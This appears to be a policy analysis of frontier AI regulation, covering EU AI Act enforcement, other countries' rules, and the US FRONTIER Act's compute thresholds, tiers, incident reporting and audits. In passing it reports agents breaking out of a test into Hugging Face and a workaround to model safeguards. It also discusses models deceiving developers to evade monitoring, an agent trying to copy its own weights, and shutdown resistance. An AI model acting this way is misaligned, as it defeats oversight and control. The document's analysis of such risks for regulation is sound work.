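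The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. One set of requests asked makers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

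On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still had no overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

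By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no recall under these powers. Four months is a short time, since EU competition cases against technology companies often take years. But the Commission's limited capacity is a reason to doubt that heavier measures will follow soon. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an earlier count by Agence Europe had only about 40 working on AI safety. The EU currently relies on companies' own declarations about their computing power and test results, and several civil society groups have urged it to build the capacity to check them.

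The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). An anonymous EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers on American AI companies because Europe depends heavily on their technology.

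### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and it is unclear how far the Act applies at that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a matching exclusion in the Act's article on scope. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that these exclusions leave Europeans unprotected while a model is in development.

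The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower position from another official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. This legal question underlies what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the law's first enforcement test.

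The Commission's reading has some support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its use, which would mean little if the law covered nothing before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as equivalent to release, such as when a company needs the model in-house to provide a service to others. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might qualify.

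A law that starts to apply when a model escapes does little to prevent the escape. A company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would also have strong reason to challenge the Commission in court.

For now, the Act influences development mostly when a company plans to release its model. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe must tell the Commission about it early and later show how the model was tested. This gives the company a reason to test during development, which the Code's signatories have promised to do. The Act matters much less to a company that keeps a model in-house for its own research. The EU was therefore the first to pass a lasting statute that affects frontier model development, but it has not clearly imposed requirements on development itself.

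### The Brussels effect

The EU could still have the most effect on developers if they followed its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act.

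The de facto effect depends on two decisions. A company first decides whether European sales are worth the cost of complying. If they are, it decides whether to make a separate European version or sell the compliant version everywhere. A separate version makes sense only if it costs less than following the EU rule in the rest of the world. The cost of a separate version depends largely on how early in production the two versions would have to diverge, because the company has to do everything after that point twice.

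Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and an EU rule about training adds $20 million. The company will train one compliant model and use it everywhere, because a second training run would cost fifty times as much as compliance. If the rule instead requires a label on AI-generated images, the company can add the label only for European users at almost no cost. On this reasoning, duties to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect it from theft should spread worldwide, while duties about labels, consent forms and particular features often won't.

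OpenAI's response to a dispute with Italy fits this reasoning fairly well. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. It then gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, while users everywhere got a new switch to turn off chat history.

Companies have also responded by launching products elsewhere first and in Europe later, a third option besides offering one version everywhere or a separate version for Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later. Meta went further in 2024 and did not release in the EU the Llama models that could process images, although it kept offering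 the text-only versions there.

These delays show that developers will give up some European revenue for a while, but they aren't good evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Questions about privacy law delayed Bard, and Sora was also late in Britain, where the Act does not apply. No leading American developer has left Europe since the duties began, and most of them signed the Code.

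It is harder to show that the Act has changed how developers build models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties applied, and they were already doing most of what the Code calls for. The Code's main effect may be to make backing out harder. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival catches up, but a signatory that stopped its testing would have to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

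Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was particularly likely when large American technology companies make what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Nobody can test that prediction yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

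California's SB 53 shows signs of a de jure effect, since it relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, as the EU's Code does. But California's legislators could have taken the idea of a safety framework from the companies, and they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, rather than the EU's 10^25.

### China's rules for public AI services

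China had binding rules for generative AI before Europe did. Its Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Registration is formally only a filing, but officials can hold it up, so it works much like a licence to launch. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public at the end of that month, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

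The assessment mainly covers content. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites subversion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

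Rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage the user's emotions have been in force since July 2026. The draft that the regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human when someone threatened suicide.

None of these rules restricts training a frontier model because of its size or dangerous capabilities. The data rules affect training, since a developer has to filter its training data beforehand. But the 2023 measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could train a very large model and use it internally without registering it.

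China was the first to legislate on generative AI services, and it controls their launch more tightly than the EU, which doesn't require approval before release. The Chinese government already decides which chatbots may open to the public, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities fairly easily. China's rules have little effect on American frontier developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

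### Britain and South Korea

Britain has relied on testing instead of legislation. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Developers voluntarily let the institute examine some models before release. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill since taking office that year.

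Even so, the British got access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the EU did. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), Anthropic was negotiating access in early June 2026 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would have taken the model beyond the United States and Britain for the first time. The EU's enforcement powers had not started yet, so it too depended on the company's goodwill. IAPP reported that Regnier had said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once those powers began. The British arrangement has no such legal backing, and a developer can end it.

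South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose system took at least 10^26 operations to train must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. On paper, the law regulates development about as extensively as the EU's does. But the ministry promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than a frontier developer spends on a day of training.

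### How late the United States is

| Government | Binding national or EU law | Reach into development | Effect on American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI services, August 2023 | Rules on training data, but no limit on dangerous capabilities | Slight |
| European Union | AI Act, 2024; model duties since August 2025 | Indirect for models meant for Europe; disputed for testing | Moderate: most signed the Code and report incidents |
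| South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Risk management above 10^26 operations, with very small fines | Slight so far |
| United Kingdom | None for frontier models | Testing by agreement | Some, through test results |
| United States | None for frontier developers | No federal duty; some state duties | Potentially the greatest, as the June 2026 order showed |

The United States is late in passing a law on frontier AI, but it imposed a binding duty on developers nearly two years before the EU's duties applied. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

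Yet no foreign government has changed what an American developer does as abruptly as the US government did on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export law after officials learned of a way around the safeguards on its most capable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow, but it could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans.

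This works the same way as the Brussels effect, except that Washington sets the rule. The order applied to only some users, but the company could not separate them from the rest. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". The EU had to negotiate with the American government for access to a private company's product. Washington lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank. But it took months for the EU to be able to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again.

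The episode doesn't prove that the United States would use such power well, or use it to make training safer. The order dealt with who could use finished models and didn't limit the training of new ones. But the episode shows how unequal the two sides' powers are, since even under the Commission's heaviest sanction, a recall, a developer would lose only its European sales.

The EU's AI Act would matter more if the United States continued to do nothing. It would then be the most demanding law on frontier models that carries a serious fine, and any developer with European customers would have to take it into account. But how strictly the Commission enforces the Act also depends partly on American choices, because it must weigh each penalty against the risk of US retaliation.

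EU leaders seem to accept that they need American agreement. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping a weaker Trump would make one more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to discuss worldwide rules with American legislators but expects slow progress.

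## Whether to regulate uses, models or companies, and where to set the threshold

An AI law can regulate particular uses of AI (such as deciding who gets a loan), models with certain properties, or the companies that develop them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules and found that they largely agree on how developers should manage risk but differ on what to regulate.

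Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loan applications. A rule about uses would make the bank check its decisions for unfairness, while a rule about models would make the developer test the model before the bank could use it. A rule about companies could cover nearly anything the developer does, including how it vets its staff and secures its computers, even before it has any customers.

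### Rules for uses

The case for regulating uses is that the same model can repair a hospital's software or break into it, and a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do. A bank that uses a model to make lending decisions also knows more about lending than the developer does. Rules about uses also leave researchers free to experiment.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an influential argument against controlling AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to remain in control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can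 obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing model weights.

Their objection to nonproliferation is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, falling costs let more people use it, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. Restrictions would also leave the market to fewer companies, so one flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping dangerous models scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked one.

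Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put defences where an attack would happen. A terrorist who gets advice on pathogens from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous substances, which works whether or not the attacker used AI. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they conceded that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and thought governments should spend that time strengthening schools, hospitals and power grids.

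This is a good argument about misuse, because an attacker has to pass through several steps that other people can guard. It is weaker for a model that causes harm on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, with disastrous results) a speculative risk, partly because an organisation would want to see a system perform reliably in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, when developers are supposed to find out whether a system is reliable. It was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute their view, but the agents had enough access during the test to do damage.

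Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose regulating uses as such, and they warn that doing so can go wrong. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats software that reads a scanned form like software that rejects an applicant. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, had this defect. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses it as the main example of use-based regulation. The bill would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

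### Rules for models

A danger that arises in training is present in every product that uses the model. The developer can look for it once, while thousands of customers would each have to look for it with less expertise and less access. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that regulating users makes little sense if the worry is that the model will blackmail or defraud them.

Regulating a product works best when the product stays the same. A drug's approval can remain valid because the drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. AI developers keep retraining their models, combining them and connecting them to new tools, so a law on models has to say when a changed model counts as a new one. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Publishing the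 weights or adding a feature could qualify. The bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the criteria.

Some dangers also come from a combination of models, or from something other than a model, such as a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but they could be dangerous together. A foreign government might also steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model, which testing the developer's models would not prevent.

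### Rules for companies and the problem of internal use

Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want the law to apply to large AI developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare these developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. That risk is why American law regulates many financial companies themselves instead of only approving their products.

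The strongest reason for this approach is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. A developer may have a new model write code, trade on financial markets or help train the next model for months before releasing it. If the model has hidden flaws, it could pass them on to its successors or weaken the security systems it is supposed to monitor. A thief could also copy the weights. A law that applies only at release would come too late to address these risks, and a law governing the developer's customers would not cover them.

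The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap. Its definition of "deploy" covers giving a model to a third party but not using it in-house, so a developer doesn't have to publish the report required with each new release while the model stays inside the company. But large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict that use in an emergency, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan is rewriting the bill and adding disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, work that would mostly happen inside the developer.

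Rules for companies are also easier to maintain. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and legislators can follow those firms' spending more easily than changes in training methods. A high spending threshold spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the developers that matter most.

A company might try to evade the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and the FRONTIER Act likewise counts spending by a developer's affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate needs fixing, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary the parent owns directly, though a court might well reject that reading.

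The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies too small for the regulation to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

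A more radical proposal shows why the definition of a covered company matters. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would require a public charter for every AI company and have Congress approve those worth $1 billion or more. Her framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Without a definition, it is unclear whether the framework covers a bank that builds its own fraud detector.

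### How to count training computation

Most American proposals for frontier AI start from the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. It also roughly predicts how capable the model will be, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between computation and performance. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track which companies are scaling up by the resources they use, and can then put the burden of regulation on the big companies best able to bear it.

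The standard approximation for the number of operations, C, needed to train a language model is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

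Take a model with 200 billion parameters (2×10^11) and 30 trillion tokens of training data (3×10^13):

C = 6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25

A training run of 3.6×10^25 operations is about a third of the 10^26 in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model. If the developer then uses another 7×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards good attempts, the total rises to 1.06×10^26. The model is now over the threshold, because the Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

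Reinforcement learning accounts for two-thirds of the total in this example. In mid-2025, industry observers put all training after the original run at only 10 to 20% of a model's training computation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. That was up from about 1% when governments first adopted compute thresholds, and many observers expected the share to keep growing. A law that counted only the original run would miss a growing share of the computation.

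Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to write that data should count toward the threshold. They also ask how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions neither case. Suppose a developer used 9.6×10^25 operations on training and 5×10^24 on writing the data. Its total would be just over the threshold if both counted and just under it if only the training did. Developers would have a reason to design their training to exploit such gaps, and regulators would have to examine their records closely to detect it.

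The threshold of 10^26 operations is also somewhat arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that point. When California's legislature used the figure in SB 1047, most supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often rely on approximate measures, so this is a reasonable use of a threshold, but the figure needs revising as the technology changes.

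### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act combines a test for models with a test for companies. A developer comes under the Act when it starts to train a model above the threshold. Its revenue and AI spending then determine how many of the Act's duties apply. Both are totals for the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates, and the developer recalculates them on the first day of each month.

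| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Any amount |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Larkspur, an invented start-up, trained the model in the example above. Over three years it has spent $1.4 billion on AI and taken in $30 million in revenue. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, because it meets the spending test but fails the revenue test. It would have to report on the models it releases and on serious incidents. Once its 36-month revenue passed $50 million, it would become a large developer at the start of the next month and would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor.

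Corvane, an invented retail and cloud computing group, has $900 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over the same period. If it has trained a model above the threshold, it is a very large developer, and a licensed private assessor would also have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. All of Corvane's revenue counts, including its retail revenue, so it would be in the top tier even if its AI business had never sold anything.

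Under the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $12 billion on a model for its own research, and sold nothing, would be in the lowest tier with Larkspur. Yet a company that keeps its most powerful model in-house is the one whose internal use most needs watching. Anthropic has proposed a test that avoids this problem. It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The laboratory would qualify on spending alone if it spent the $12 billion evenly over three years. Changing "and" to "or" in the FRONTIER Act's tiers would have a similar effect, though it would also place Larkspur in the middle tier.

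Earlier proposals relied even more on revenue. A June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had no "very large" tier and defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Utah's failed HB 286 reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's tiers may change again, since Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

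### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and a model today needs 10^26 operations to become good at, say, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Reaching the same level would take 3.3×10^25 operations after one year and about 1.1×10^25 after two. The second figure is close to the EU's threshold but far below the American one. A company could then build a model as good at hacking as today's without coming under the Act.

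The Act's fixed threshold would also eventually cover ordinary models well behind the frontier, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations as chips become cheaper. Regulators would then spend their time on companies that pose little special risk.

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act deals only with the second problem. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But such advances are often a reason to lower the computation threshold. If the first review found that a model trained with 1.1×10^25 operations could do what a 10^26 model used to do, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would have to ask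 Congress for a new law to lower the threshold.

This restriction prevents an agency from extending its own authority to thousands of small companies, and it lets a start-up below the threshold plan on staying exempt. The danger of a given capability may also decline as people prepare for it. If programmers have repaired the weaknesses that today's best model can find, a small model with the same skill in 2028 will do less harm. Such a decline is much less likely for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can send out a repair overnight. Letting the agency lower the threshold for specified dangers, after public comment and within a set limit, would keep most of the protection for small companies.

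### Small models and long reasoning

Distillation makes training computation a worse guide to a model's capability. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it answer many questions, and trains a small "student" model on the answers. If the student has 20 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens, its training takes 6 × (2×10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^24 operations, about 1% of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for later changes to a model along with its original training, but it doesn't clearly count the computation used to train a separate teacher. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher overall, though it may come close on the tasks it was trained for.

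Small models were already performing well before the Act existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. They think it unlikely that the mini models used 10^26 operations, and they ask whether hundreds of small models working together are really less dangerous than one large model.

The Act requires a large developer to have a safety plan, but the plan has to cover only its frontier models, those above the threshold. A distilled model from the same company could therefore fall outside the plan. This is a weakness of the Act's mixed design, which identifies large companies but attaches many of their duties to particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered developer regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in any of its models or systems.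 That would remove the need to decide which models count, at least for developers already under the law.

A training threshold also misses improvements that don't require more training. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and these models do better on many tasks with more reasoning. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use about 2×10^14 operations to write 500 tokens and a hundred times as many to reason through 50,000. None of these operations count towards the 10^26-operation threshold, even if the longer reasoning enables the model to plan a cyberattack. If models learn continuously while people use them, it may also become hard to distinguish training from use.

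In early 2025, Caputo saw increasing evidence that progress through ever larger initial training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by including reinforcement learning. Training computation still helps identify companies with the resources to build frontier models, even as it becomes a worse measure of how dangerous any particular model is.

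### Testing for capabilities instead

A law could define its target by what a model can do, without using a computation threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does this. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the model down. A model's size would not affect whether it qualified, which would meet Newsom's objection to selecting models by their cost and scale.

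If a law covers only models with dangerous abilities or tendencies, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. Experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them, and measurement is hardest during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. A model may also do worse in a test than it could with better instructions or more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring it under the law.

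These objections to using capability tests to decide who is covered are much weaker once a developer is covered, because a law can then require it to run the tests and penalise it for failing to. The law can use computation and spending, which are fairly easy to check in advance, to identify the companies that must test, and use the test results to determine what precautions a particular model needs. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this plan for large developers, whose safety plans must set risk thresholds and say how the company assesses each frontier model against them. Extending those assessments to a covered company's smaller models would cover its distilled models. A small company that never crosses the threshold would still not be covered, and the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be the only ones available in that case.

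## Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits

California, New York and Illinois already make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would extend these duties to the whole country and have outsiders check developers' work. The value of those checks depends on who does them and on how well anyone can measure the danger.

### One developer's first year

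Corvane, the invented retail and cloud computing group from the previous section, is in the Act's top tier, so all the duties apply to it. Suppose Congress passes the July 2026 version of the bill and the president signs it on 1 July 2027. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has until 28 December 2027 to write rules on safety plans and on licences for independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs are private assessors who judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose the Under Secretary licenses the first one on 1 March 2028. The table shows Corvane's first year under sections 4 and 5 of the U.S. House text.

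| Date | Event | What Corvane must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | A year has passed since enactment | Have a published safety plan, an auditor under contract and a registration with the Under Secretary |
| 12 September 2028 | Corvane releases a new model | Publish a transparency report by the time of release |
| 5 November 2028, 9 a.m. | Security staff find that an intruder has copied a model's weights | Report confidentially to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on 8 November |
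| 20 January 2029 | The auditor delivers its report | Publish a summary and a redacted copy by 19 February |
| 1 March 2029 | A year has passed since the first IVO licence | Have an IVO under contract |
| 1 May 2029 | The IVO sends its first report to Corvane and the Under Secretary | Answer the IVO by 15 May; report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy by 31 May |

The safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, must explain how Corvane decides whether a capability is dangerous, how it tests its models for such capabilities, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it in-house. It must also explain how Corvane protects model weights and responds to incidents. Corvane would break federal law if it didn't follow its plan. It could still weaken the plan, as long as the new version met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements and Corvane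 published a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

The transparency report covers a single model and gives its intended uses and restrictions, the results of Corvane's risk assessments, and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. Corvane may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. The Act forbids knowingly false statements in this report, with an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Section 4 has no such ban for the safety plan or incident reports, though other federal law already punishes lying to a government agency.

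A violation of section 4 can cost up to $1 million, and each day that it continues counts as another violation. Section 5 sets the same penalty for a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses a report. If Corvane published its safety plan 20 days late, the maximum fine would be $20 million. Corvane spends $60 billion on AI over three years, or about $55 million a day, so one continuing violation would add less than 2% to its AI budget. An injunction would be a greater threat, because executives who defy a judge risk being held in contempt. The US Attorney General can ask a judge for one, as can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports.

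To register, a large developer files a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing, but section 4 gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting the statement, so registration is less like a licence than it looks. The fine for not filing is only $10,000 a day.

### Incidents and near misses

Four events count as a "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that only one of the four requires harm. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so Corvane couldn't delay its report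 by prolonging its investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Corvane must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control". Most people would say OpenAI lost control of its agents when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026. A lawyer might argue that it hadn't, because its staff could still have switched them off. The Under Secretary can ask for more information in each report, but the bill doesn't expressly tell the office to define the phrase.

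The July text does not require developers to report near misses. If a firewall stopped one of Corvane's agents from copying its own weights to an outside server, Corvane would have to report the attempt only if the agent had also deceived the company. Nobody would have gained access or been harmed, and Corvane would have kept control. The same attempt might succeed at a developer with a worse firewall. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

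Trahan's revision would add near misses to the reports. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe an expansion of safety incident reporting. Near misses will be hard to define well, because agents fail in odd ways all the time, and a rule that covered every failure would make the serious ones hard to find. A narrower rule could cover a model's attempts to get past a security control that kept it from causing one of the catastrophes listed in the Act. Firms would also report more candidly if promptly reporting a near miss couldn't itself lead to a fine.

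Employees will often know about a near miss or a skipped test before anyone outside does. The July bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, so an employee could too. But it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation of the Act, as Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A Corvane engineer who learned that the company had released a model without a promised test would have nowhere to report it unless something had already gone wrong. Sections 4 and 5 don't protect the engineer from dismissal either.

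The other main addition Lau and colleagues describe is the disclosure and auditing of recursive self-improvement. Under the July bill, Corvane must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models at least every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. Corvane could hand most of its research to its own models and leave this change out of the summary if it saw no catastrophic risk in it. Useful disclosures under the revision might include how much computing power the models direct and which decisions still need a person's approval. Officials would then learn of the change even if the company considered it harmless, as it has a strong incentive to do.

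All of this could still change. Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Checking the conduct and checking the plan

The Act provides for two outside checks. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combined them in a single "audit and assessment".

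| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its own plan? | Are the plan and the safeguards adequate? |
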